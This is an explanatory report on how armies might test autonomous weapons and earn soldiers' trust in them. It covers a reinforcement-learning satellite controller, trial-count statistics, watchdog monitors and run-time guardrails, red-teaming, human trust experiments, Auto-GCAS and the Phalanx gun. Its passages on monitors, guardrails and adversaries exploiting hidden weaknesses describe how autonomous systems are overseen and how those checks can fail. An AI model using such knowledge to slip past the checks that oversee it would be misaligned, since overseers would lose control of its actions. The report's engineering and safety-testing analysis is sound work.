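The system was a neural network that steered a small satellite. It had learned by trial and error, with rewards, over many simulated attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

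The team first ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, including searches for conditions that would make the network fail, and then used a more detailed model of the satellite. It then ran ten tests with the software on the spacecraft's processor, connected to a simulator. These revealed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that its calculation of the commands contained an error. Eight more tests added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. The network controlled the satellite in orbit only after all these tests.

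The tests were closed-loop, meaning that what the software did affected what it sensed next. Recorded video can show whether the road robot labels people correctly, but it can't show that the robot, after turning its camera towards a barking dog, misses a man across the road.

In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor clear of the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it stopped meeting the target requirement, because it had to turn away as the Sun approached. The team also tested a watchdog, a program that uses the network's internal activity to predict how well the network will perform. The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the requirement.

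The ground tests matched the flight closely, but the researchers made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They say that predicting a flight exactly is nearly impossible, so ground tests are mainly useful for showing trends and likely bounds. The watchdog result they present comes from a scenario similar to the watchdog's simulated training data, so it doesn't show that the watchdog would warn of something new.

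The satellite is also an easier case than an armed robot. The case study left out sensing and perception, which are the hardest part of deciding whom to shoot. An armed robot also has to recognize people who may disguise themselves, a difficulty the satellite doesn't have with the Sun.

Field trials of armed robots must make danger realistic without exposing anyone to it. One method from space operations mixes real and simulated conditions. Two satellites 50 kilometres apart can practise a close approach while their software treats them as 1 kilometre apart. An army could similarly add simulated attackers to the robot's camera feed while real soldiers work around it and its gun fires blanks.

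Testers must also prevent developers from tuning the robot to the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the ones the software learned from.

### Readiness and trust on separate scales

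Engineers have long graded the maturity of technology from 1 to 9. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, adapted this scale to autonomy and added a second scale for trust. The table shows some of the levels.

| Level | Readiness of the autonomy | Trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has identified a use, but there is no code | Its designer finds the concept acceptable |
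| 3 | The basic functions work in simple simulations | A tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable |
| 5 | It works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator does, in a simulated environment |
| 7 | It works in a prototype, in the final environment or a close copy | An operator does, in an operational environment |
| 8 | It has passed all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator does, in many conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
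| 9 | It has succeeded in real missions for more than one programme | The whole community of operators does |

A system can be at different levels on the trust and readiness scales. High trust in a system with low readiness is over-confidence, and the reverse is under-confidence. The two scales match the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, and they give armies a way to record both.

The top level of readiness requires success in real missions, so a robot that has met every requirement of force development and training is still at level 8. On the trust scale, a system can't reach level 8 if its operator has only watched good runs.

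The levels describe kinds of evidence but not how much is enough. Level 4 of the readiness scale, for example, allows a "relatively small but sufficient" number of scenarios. An army therefore can't use the scales to decide whether 30 successful nights are enough evidence for a gun.

### How many trials?

Suppose that each trial is one encounter with a harmless person, and that the robot has the same chance *p* of shooting in every trial, whatever happened in the others. It will get through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a robot with that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

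(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is roughly 3/*p*. The last column assumes testers can stage 20 encounters a night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Nights of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 15,000 (41 years) |

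The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a robot that fails once in 1,000 encounters has at most one chance in twenty of passing 2,995 trials. It is not the probability that a robot that passes is reliable enough. If twenty manufacturers each submit a robot with exactly that failure rate, one will pass on average.

The test can also reject good robots. A robot that fails only once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the standard, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Testers can allow for this by accepting one failure, but then they need about 4,740 trials. They have to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If they aim for 2,995 clean trials and extend the test to 4,740 only after a failure, a robot that fails once in 1,000 encounters will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

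Real programmes rarely come close to these numbers. The four scored robot crews at Fort Carson had 28 live-fire engagements between them. Even if all 28 had been perfect, and the robots had done everything themselves, the result would only have ruled out failure rates above about 10 per cent. The satellite controller had eight full hardware tests, which, if all were clean, would rule out rates above about 31 per cent. Its thousands of simulated runs are enough to rule out rates above about one in 1,000, but only for the simulated satellite.

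The formula also overstates how much trials show, because it treats them as independent. Twenty encounters on the same night share the same fog, lens and perhaps actors. In the worst case, they all succeed or fail together, so each night counts as only one trial. Then 150 nights without a failure would show only that failures occur on fewer than about 2 per cent of nights.

Testers can find faults faster by concentrating on difficult cases, as the satellite team did. But if the robot fails in 5 per cent of these cases, its failure rate on the road could be far lower, or higher if the enemy creates harder ones. Another shortcut is to plot failures over successive versions and project the improvement forward. The Department of Defense recommends such growth curves but cautions that most of the models behind them don't account for changes in the environment.

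The choice of what to measure also matters. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of an AI system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, a robot could label 2,995 people correctly and still guard a road badly if it takes too long over each one.

### A simpler controller

If software is too complicated to test adequately, engineers can limit the damage it can do. Run-time assurance places a second program between the autonomous software and the motors or weapon. This program checks each command, lets safe ones through, and changes or replaces unsafe ones. It doesn't need information about why the autonomous software issued a command, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

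NASA's Curiosity rover has such a safeguard. While the rover drives on Mars, its software checks its condition eight times a second and stops it if, for instance, it tilts too far. Other safeguards hand control to a backup that can finish the mission, or adjust a command just enough to make it safe. For the road robot, a guardrail could stop the gun from firing towards the village or beyond the marker posts.

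Engineers can sometimes prove that such a guardrail works. In formal verification, they build a mathematical model of a design and show that the design can't break a stated rule in any situation the model covers. The method suits a rule such as "never fire outside this arc", but it doesn't suit neural networks well because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, the available methods can handle only small problems over short periods. Even a valid proof depends on its assumptions. If jamming or a knock throws off the robot's direction readings, it may fire at the village even though its software applies the rule correctly.

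Guardrails can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose the main software would shoot one harmless person in 1,000, and a guardrail blocks nine out of ten of those shots. Wrong shots fall to one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean trials to show directly. Testing the two parts separately takes only 2,995 clean trials of the software, plus 29 deliberate errors that the guardrail blocks every time. The combined confidence is then at least 90 per cent. But this works only if the guardrail catches real errors as reliably as staged ones. Mud on a shared lens could cause the software to detect a rifle that isn't there and the guardrail to miss the error.

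A simple controller is least able to prevent the worst mistake, which is shooting a civilian. It can check an angle or a distance, but it can't check that a man is a farmer without solving the same identification problem as the main software. The Department of Defense calls defining the boundary of safe behaviour a significant challenge, and for a gun much of that boundary depends on telling apart people who look alike.

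Military robots also do not always have a safe state to fall back on. A satellite in trouble can turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions, but a robot that stops guarding a road leaves sleeping troops unprotected.

### When the enemy chooses the trials

The trial count assumes that the robot will fail at the same rate in war as in testing, but an enemy will try to raise that rate. Suppose that one in every 1,000 ways of approaching the robot makes it overlook an attacker. Testers who pick approaches at random will measure a failure rate of one in 1,000. An enemy who finds the approach that works will use it every time, and the robot's failure rate will then be close to 100 per cent.

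The weakness may be one that no tester would think to look for. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software is supposed to recognise stop signs but has learned to stop at a certain shade of red. An enemy who discovered this could halt a convoy by painting an object that colour.

Armies can respond with adversarial testing, in which a "red team" tries to deceive, jam or hack the robot and developers fix the weaknesses it finds. This is probably the best way to discover problems before an opponent does, but it can't establish how many remain, because the red team has to guess what the opponent will try. Good information about that is scarce, since adversaries hide their tactics and deliberately mislead observers.

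Militaries also use robots in places and jobs for which nobody tested them. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) found that troops often used unmanned systems in ways their designers hadn't anticipated, and that most experience came from wars in which the enemy posed little threat to the systems. Jamming in Ukraine has since made that experience look even less relevant. The 2025 guidebook's examples include a surveillance aircraft that depends on GPS but has to work where the enemy is blocking the signal, and a vehicle that learned to drive on marked American roads but has to drive in Britain.

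The obvious answer is a narrow operating envelope, which greatly reduces what testers have to cover. The robot on the road could have permission to fire only on its own two kilometres of dry road, where a few hundred nights of trials would give useful evidence of its reliability. But somebody or something has to notice when conditions leave the envelope. A new kind of camouflage is harder to notice than rain, and the watchdog programs meant to recognise unfamiliar conditions need testing too. An enemy who learns the limits of the envelope can also plan attacks outside it.

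Even without an enemy, testers can't try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and crowding, with ten possible settings each, give 10 billion combinations. The Department of Defense estimates that there are billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system. Simulation can cover many more of them than field trials can, and testers can check its accuracy by running the same scenarios in both. If the simulator predicts the robot's behaviour well on 200 nights whose data weren't used to develop it, testers have more reason to trust its predictions for similar nights. They have much less reason to trust it for situations without field data, such as rare accidents and new enemy tactics.

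#### After an update

An update to the identification software may remove one error and introduce another, so the old trials no longer establish the robot's failure rate. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, a count that takes 150 nights can't be finished before the next update. Engineers can keep the firing software separate from the rest, so that a new map display doesn't cast doubt on earlier tests of firing. They can also rerun old tests automatically in simulation, but they still need a reason to believe that the update didn't affect anything those tests failed to cover.

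Robots that keep learning in the field would be even harder to prove reliable. The Department of Defense imagines a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it useless on a dirt road. Hobbs and colleagues consider learning in orbit beyond the scope of their framework, but they expect its safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails.

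Monitoring after fielding can catch some of what trials miss. The Department of Defense manual calls for timely detection of changes in the data a system receives, and for support for switching the system off or returning it to an earlier version. But monitoring can be slow. If a robot's rate of shooting harmless people rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and it meets five harmless people a night, its next such mistake will take 20 nights on average. The evidence of the change would be a harmless person's death, and one death might not be enough to distinguish a worse robot from bad luck.

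#### Many robots

Ten robots that each have a clean record can still fail when they operate together. One robot's gunfire might look like an attack to another, a situation that trials of single robots never produce. Among ten robots, there are 45 pairs in which this could happen.

Identical software also makes additional robots less useful as a safeguard. Two robots watching the same road, each of which misses one attacker in 100, would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But robots with the same software and similar cameras may overlook the same people, in which case the second robot adds almost no protection.

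### Testing people and machines together

Even if the robot guarding the road had full autonomy in firing, someone would still have to decide when to switch it on, notice when conditions have changed and keep the troops out of its way. An assurance case therefore has to cover people as well as the robot, and current methods are weakest at covering people.

*Beyond Human Error*, a problem statement from CRUSER, a robotics programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the safety assessment of autonomous systems as an open basic research problem. It says existing methods, including MIL-STD-882E, fall short. In particular, no method connects the properties a whole system should always have with software requirements that engineers can verify, especially when people and machines work as a team.

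For the company on the road, such a property might be "the gun never fires while a friendly patrol is in front of it". Engineers can turn part of this into a software rule, such as "don't fire if a friendly radio beacon is within the arc". The rest depends on whether the patrol carries working beacons, whether the sergeant remembers to tell the operator about a change of route, and whether the operator then switches the gun off. There is no accepted way to turn those human steps into requirements and prove that the people and the machine together are safe.

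CRUSER expects commanders to avoid machines they can't trust, however advanced, if they remain responsible for what the machines do. Its problem statement gives no data for this, and some officers in Lushenko's experiments supported systems they didn't much trust. The argument is more plausible for a commander who has to switch on a particular gun than for an officer answering a survey.

Official guidance calls for testing people and machines as a team but doesn't yet offer good ways to do it. The Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Nine months later, the Department of Defense guidebook described its measures of human-autonomy teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature. According to the guidebook, questionnaires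 aren't enough, and reaction times and accuracy may miss much of what matters. Current assessments also rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners.

The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, and the Department planned to update it once test procedures for them matured. Its procedures therefore wouldn't cover a military robot that learned as the satellite controller did. In 2025, the Department of Defense published more guidance, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, but its later guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't claim that the recommended methods are enough to guarantee success.

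Adding people also makes the trial count weaker evidence. A robot with fixed software changes only through wear between its first trial and its thousandth, but its operator learns how the robot behaves, comes to recognise the testers' usual tricks and may stop paying attention. If testers use one crew throughout, they learn only about an unusually experienced crew. Bringing in a new crew every ten trials would take 300 crews to reach 2,995 trials, and the army would still field the robot with soldiers who weren't in the tests.

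## Whether reliability shown in training earns trust

Suppose the robot on the road has passed 2,995 trials without shooting anyone harmless, but the soldiers who will sleep beside it didn't see the trials. The trials can earn their trust only if the soldiers hear about them, believe the report and think their own road is enough like the test site. Soldiers who train with the robot can judge it for themselves, but they see far fewer runs. If a robot shoots one in every 1,000 harmless people it encounters, about 97 per cent of platoons that each watch 30 such encounters will see no mistakes.

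People may therefore not trust a robot with a sound record, or may trust one too much after a short, lucky record. The most direct way to test how a record affects trust is to vary a robot's reliability, keep everything else the same and compare how much people trust it.

### After one mistake

*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) describes a simulation in which participants watched a squad of soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course while also looking out for targets. The soldiers always reacted correctly to what they met, but the robot sometimes misread the situation and did the wrong thing. A display always showed the reasons for the robot's actions and their expected outcome, and in some runs it also showed the underlying logic. Each participant saw a reliable and an unreliable robot, each with and without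 the underlying logic.

The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), a press release about the study, reports that people who saw the robot make an error trusted it less than people who hadn't. They kept rating it less reliable even when it made no more errors. The ratings slowly recovered, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. The extra explanation didn't prevent any of this, and it raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

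The researchers controlled the robot's reliability, so their results are direct evidence that it affects trust. The evidence is stronger that mistakes reduce trust than that successes increase it, because participants may have assumed from the start that the robot worked. Participants also only observed the robot, and its mistakes couldn't hurt them. Wright and colleagues found that reliability didn't affect participants' workload, their awareness of the situation or how well they spotted targets.

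The lasting drop in ratings may be reasonable. Someone who initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely should estimate a robot's rate at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. That gives 95 per cent after 20 successes in 20 attempts, but 91 per cent if one of the 20 failed. The robot would then need another 22 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 95 per cent.

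Relying on training to earn soldiers' trust creates a problem for force development. Good testers look for difficult cases, so soldiers who watch the tests will see the robot fail more often than it would in ordinary use. An army could preserve their trust by showing them only easy runs, but then they would not learn when the robot is likely to fail.

### How trust might build up

In a simple invented model of how successes and failures could combine, a soldier's trust, *T*, ranges from 0 to 1. Each success adds 0.05(1 − *T*), a twentieth of the remaining distance to full trust. Each failure subtracts 0.3*T*, 30 per cent of the soldier's current trust. The values 0.05 and 0.3 are arbitrary, except that the second is larger so that failures count for more.

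If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, the average change in trust after each task is:

0.05*p*(1 − *T*) − 0.3(1 − *p*)*T*

Average trust settles where this is zero, at:

*T* = 0.05*p* / (0.05*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

| Robot's reliability | Average trust settles at | Trust after one failure from that level | Successes in a row needed to recover | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
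| 90% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 8 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 14 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 35 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 77 | 1,000 |

More reliable robots earn more trust, as the claim predicts, but with diminishing returns. Increasing reliability from 95 to 99 per cent removes four-fifths of the failures and raises trust by 0.18. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures but raises trust by only about 0.05. The second improvement could matter a great deal to a farmer walking past the gun, even though the soldiers would barely notice it.

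Short training makes the problem worse. A soldier whose trust starts at 0.5 and who sees 20 successes in a row ends at 0.82, whatever the robot's true reliability. A robot that is 95 per cent reliable has a 36 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The soldier would then leave training with more trust than longer experience would support.

The order of events also matters. If one of the 20 runs fails, the soldier ends at 0.75 if the failure comes first and 0.57 if it comes last. Someone estimating a fixed success rate should reach the same answer either way. But giving recent runs more weight makes sense if the manufacturer has just updated the software or the weather has changed.

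Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a more flexible model to data from 51 unpaid volunteers who supervised simulated robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. The volunteers could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. After a minute's practice, each volunteer did two full sessions. The researchers fitted the model to data from the first session and tested it on data from the second.

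Like the invented model, theirs calculates new trust from old trust and the latest performance, and lets people respond differently to good and bad performance. They sorted the participants into three groups:

- *Ambivalent* (59.2 per cent), whose trust rose and fell at roughly similar speeds.
- *Pessimistic* (32.6 per cent), who were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
- *Optimistic* (8.2 per cent), who were quick to gain it and slow to lose it.

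(The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two volunteers seem to be missing from this step.)

In the invented model, 95 per cent of a soldier's trust carries over after a success but only 70 per cent after a failure. This is the pessimistic pattern, so the model would describe only about a third of these volunteers. A platoon could contain all three kinds of people, and the same training would leave them with different levels of trust.

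The models also define good performance differently. In the invented model, every success raises trust. Williams and colleagues instead compared the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with a longer-term average, which represented what the person had come to expect. The same rate could therefore count as good after a slow start but bad after a fast one. If soldiers judge robots this way, they will be harder to please after a long run of excellent results.

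Neither model can yet be relied on to predict how soldiers will behave. For the pessimistic group, the fitted effect of performance on trust is negative, which, taken literally, means that finding survivors faster lowered their trust. The performance measure probably didn't capture what these people were reacting to. Some volunteers also responded differently in the second session than in the first. The largest errors were smaller for models fitted to the pessimistic and optimistic groups than for models fitted to each individual.

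### Marines who taught their robot

If watching a robot builds soldiers' trust in it, helping to shape its behaviour might build even more. Earlier research had found, but only in simulation, that people trusted software more when they helped develop its behaviour. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the effect carried over to a real robot.

The participants were 40 infantry Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, taking an advanced course at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. Nineteen played a video game in which they supposedly trained a small ground robot to behave as they wanted. The other 21 played a version that taught them what a ready-made robot could and couldn't do. The researchers told this group that a leading Silicon Valley firm had written the robot's software.

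Each Marine then chose whether a real robot should scout a courtyard and clear a room by itself or under remote control. The researchers told anyone who chose remote control that it wasn't working, so everyone got the "autonomous" robot, which a hidden researcher was actually driving. The driver imitated the habits each Marine had shown in the game for the first group and followed the same script every time for the second.

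While the robot worked, the Marine counted blocks on one screen and could check the robot's camera on another. The counting stood in for the other jobs a squad leader has to do at the same time, such as coordinating with neighbouring units. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the Marine looked, because people who trust a robot should need to check on it less. At the end, the researchers asked whether the Marine would send a fire team across the courtyard, then gave out a trust questionnaire.

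| Measure | "Trained" the robot | Ready-made robot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous operation | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | .167 |
| Trust questionnaire (out of 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 | .75 |
| Glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 | .82 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two kinds of preparation have the same effect. Researchers usually want it below .05, and none of these is close to that. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much the robot slowed their counting (*p* = .47), in their reaction times or in how long they looked at each screen.

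The only significant difference was that Marines who trained the robot spent 28 per cent longer on the game. Yurkovich and colleagues connect this with the tendency to value things more after helping to build them. But the two groups played different versions, and teaching a robot may take longer than learning to drive one.

#### What 40 people can show

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two groups are the same. The first group chose autonomous operation 20 percentage points more often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 points less often to 50 points more often. Training the robot could have made Marines slightly less willing to let it work alone, or far more so. The researchers would have needed roughly 90 Marines in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 20-point difference with a standard two-sided test. They had planned for more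 than 40, but bad weather ended the experiment early.

The questionnaire is more informative. The paper labels the spread of the trust scores as standard deviations, but its test results make sense only if these figures are standard errors. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of training the robot runs from 0.7 points less trust to 0.3 points more. A large gain in trust is therefore unlikely, at least on this questionnaire, but a small one is possible.

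Even a much larger experiment of this kind wouldn't test whether reliability shown in training earns trust. Both groups practised before they met the robot, so comparing them can't show whether practice itself raised trust. The researchers also didn't vary the robot's reliability. The Marines chose between autonomous and remote operation before they had seen the real robot do anything, and 19 of the 40 wanted remote control.

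Those 19 later reported slightly less trust than the others, 4.69 against 5.04. That difference wasn't significant either, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were, because the 19 may have trusted robots less from the start, or hearing that the remote control was broken may have lowered their trust.

The Marines also had little to lose, since nobody in the courtyard was in danger of being shot. Yurkovich and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on participants' own motivation to create a sense of risk, and recommend competition and rewards in future experiments.

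### Real weapons that broke

The US Army's Armaments Center studied trust in conditions closer to those of war. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa and colleagues measured trust among 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, across six kinds of event.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
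| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After using them |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions (11 soldiers with an armed drone) |
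| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or fired a gun mounted on a four-legged robot (6) | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

The later events were a good test of whether training earns trust, because the same soldiers' trust was measured before and after they used the weapons. If trust rose after the classroom training but fell after the company missions, for example, that would suggest the lessons had made soldiers expect too much of the weapons.

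The live-fire event went further by dividing the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. This comparison, made with real soldiers and real machines, is almost exactly what is needed to test the second ground. But Mezzacappa and colleagues report no trust scores for this or any other event, because they were still processing the data.

The drone exercise ended when all three drones were broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six users could adjust the gun's aim and complete a round of practice, and nobody fired it at the planned targets. These soldiers had set out to learn whether they could trust the weapons. They probably learned something from the breakdowns, but the paper doesn't report how their trust changed.

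The questionnaire may not have measured trust well either. The researchers used statistics to group questions whose answers rose and fell together. One group was about following the mission plan and working properly, another about danger and negligence, and a third about how the device compares with a soldier. The questions in the fourth group were favourable to the machine, but the answers ran in the opposite direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, which they attribute partly to confusing questions. An army that used this questionnaire to certify that soldiers trusted a robot could instead be certifying that the robot worked or that it didn't frighten them.

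### One robot on two missions

A robot can perform well in one exercise and disappoint soldiers in the next without any change to its software. In a Modern War Institute article, Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe how 357 West Point cadets encountered Spot, a four-legged robot, during summer training. About three-quarters had never used a robot in military training. The researchers explained Spot in a couple of minutes and let each platoon decide whether to use it.

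Several of the platoons that had to raid a group of buildings either never gave Spot an order or kept it only as a backup, and most cadets in the raid didn't trust it enough to use it until near the end. Those who used it sent it ahead to scout, climb stairs and check rooms. One cadet recalled that it set off a simulated trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty. By the end, many were suggesting other jobs for it.

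Other platoons had to hike through thick woodland to attack an enemy vehicle. Some started out excited about Spot, but they found it noisy, hesitant on rough ground and slower than they were. They lost trust in it after a few bad experiences and abandoned it.

The difference fits the idea that trust depends on the task. The cadets could infer little from a robot's record of scouting buildings about how it would handle a walk through a forest. Reliability in the narrow sense may not have been the problem, since a robot can do exactly what it is told and still be too slow to be worth bringing. But the missions differed in many other ways, and the article gives anecdotes rather than trust scores for each, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

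As at Camp Lejeune, a researcher secretly drove the robot, steering Spot as if it had understood the cadets' spoken orders. Psychologists call this the Wizard of Oz method. It lets them study reactions to autonomy before engineers have built it, and it avoids software faults that would make each platoon's experience different. It also shows how easily people can be wrong about the grounds for their trust, since a cadet who left the raid impressed by Spot's autonomy had been watching a skilled human operator.

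An army that demonstrates a robot to its own troops could mislead them in the same way, even by accident. If engineers correct the robot during a demonstration without telling the troops, the troops may credit the software with the engineers' work. Soldiers who are expected to trust full autonomy because they have seen it demonstrated should know who or what was controlling the robot.

The Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University recommends that leaders introduce robots through repeated, low-risk training and plan for how soldiers will regain trust after a failure. This might have helped the cadets who found Spot too much to take in under pressure. But repetition builds trust only if the robot works. FedScoop reported that robots joined soldiers' training at Fort Carson every day for six weeks, and the crews tested there that year still rated their vehicles poorly.

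### A system that takes the controls

Exercises last for days or weeks, but US Air Force pilots have flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014. When the system detects that the jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control and pulls the jet out of the dive. Such crashes had been the leading cause of F-16 losses and pilot deaths.

Its predecessor only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, recalls that it worked but usually reacted late and sometimes gave pull-up warnings for no reason. A false takeover is much worse than a false warning, because it could pull the jet away from its target during an attack.

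Engineers had to give pilots reasons to accept a machine that could overrule them. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) studied the system's development to see how culture, organisation and the automation's abilities affected trust and reliance. Test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the engineers could prevent nuisance activations and on how they designed the escape manoeuvre.

The system also began to save lives in service. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the system's first credited save, over Syria, brought it good publicity. Popular Science describes two more saves over Nevada, about six months apart, in which pilots lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres and the software took over in time to prevent a crash.

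A save is unusually persuasive because the pilot would almost certainly have died without the system, other pilots can easily understand what happened, and word spreads quickly between squadrons. The robot on the road can't build a similar reputation by avoiding mistakes such as shooting farmers. After 150 nights without a mistake, there is no particular event to talk about, even if that record is better evidence than a handful of dramatic rescues.

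Saves also don't show how often the system activates when it shouldn't, only that it can activate when needed. A pilot may fly hundreds of times without an activation. If pilots count each of those flights as a success, their trust will grow steadily, as in the invented model. But if they count only activations, one false activation could outweigh much of what they have heard about other people's rescues.

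*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the study's first year. Interviews suit this question because pilots can explain which events changed their minds. But they can't isolate the effect of Auto-GCAS's reliability record, because the pilots also knew how the system worked, heard what their squadrons thought of it and kept some control over it.

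A conscious pilot can override the system, so in normal flight there is a human on the loop, but if the pilot is unconscious, the software carries out the whole rescue alone. Pilots' trust could therefore come from the system's record, from their ability to override it, or from both. The system's job is also narrower than an armed robot's. It has to predict where the aircraft will go and where the ground is, but it doesn't have to decide whether anyone is an enemy.

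### A gun that fires by itself

The Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980, is more like the robot on the road because it kills. It is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it finds a target, tracks it and fires without an order. Sailors decide when to put it in that mode and can order it to hold fire.

The Phalanx, an automated shipboard gun, has a mixed record. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby and could not fire by itself. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship.

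Three incidents can't establish a failure rate, but they show why a navy might keep such a weapon after it has hit a friendly aircraft. A missile a mile away will arrive in seconds, leaving a person almost no time to approve each shot. The gun also works in a much simpler setting than a village road. It searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, usually over open water, and commanders can keep friendly aircraft away or leave the gun on standby when there is no threat.

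The navy's acceptance of the Phalanx shows that it relies on the gun, but not how much the sailors on board trust it. That acceptance also rests on a combination of trials, a narrow task, the lack of a good alternative and a way to stop the firing. The Phalanx's long service would give an infantry company some reason to believe that soldiers can accept a gun that fires by itself, but little reason to trust one that has to tell farmers from fighters.

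## Widening a system's autonomy in steps

An infantry company could start with soldiers using a tablet to control everything an armed robot does, then hand over one task at a time as they collect evidence about the software. Human control would limit the damage while the software's record is short, and a longer record would justify giving up some of that control.

A robot in this process would usually be under human control in some functions and have a record in others, although the original claim treats control and a record as alternatives. Soldiers might let it drive itself because it has driven well for months, but accept its gun only because a person has to press the button. Supervised work on the company's own road would also give its soldiers a record they have seen for themselves.

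### From remote driving to proposed targets

The table shows how the company might proceed. Its thresholds are invented, but 299 trials without a failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of one in 100 or higher.

| Stage | What the robot does by itself | Test before this stage begins | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Nothing | The radio link and stop button work in every check | The link fails, and the robot halts |
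| Autonomous driving | Follows its route | 299 drives in a row that no soldier has to correct | It leaves the track or hits something, or the ground floods |
| Autonomous search | Also points its cameras | In 300 staged approaches, it finds at least as many people as soldiers do when they steer the cameras | It misses two of the 20 soldiers who walk past in a weekly check |
| Proposed targets | Also marks people who seem armed; a soldier approves each shot | It labels 299 harmless and 299 armed people correctly | Soldiers reject two of its marks in one night, or its software changes |

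While a soldier is still driving, the software can run in the background and record where it would have steered. Engineers can compare this with the soldier's steering before they let the software move the robot. They can do the same with the cameras and the labels, so that each function has some record before it can do any harm.

The triggers need as much thought as the tests. Suppose the robot normally misses one walker in 100. If a single miss in the weekly check sent the company back to steering the cameras by hand, this would happen in about 18 per cent of weeks, and soldiers might start to ignore the rule. If the trigger were two misses, this would happen in only about one week in 59. If mud or wear raised the miss rate to one in ten, the two-miss trigger would catch the change in 61 per cent of weeks. The company would usually find out within a fortnight, which is still a long time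 to rely on a robot that misses so many walkers.

Letting a system propose targets is a bigger step than it looks. A soldier still approves every shot, but now sees a person the system has marked instead of only a picture of a road. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence warned that AI could filter information until only one decision looks rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision".

The table includes no test of whether the gun could fire by itself. Allowing it to do so would require separate evidence and a much stricter standard, and the company could decide never to allow it.

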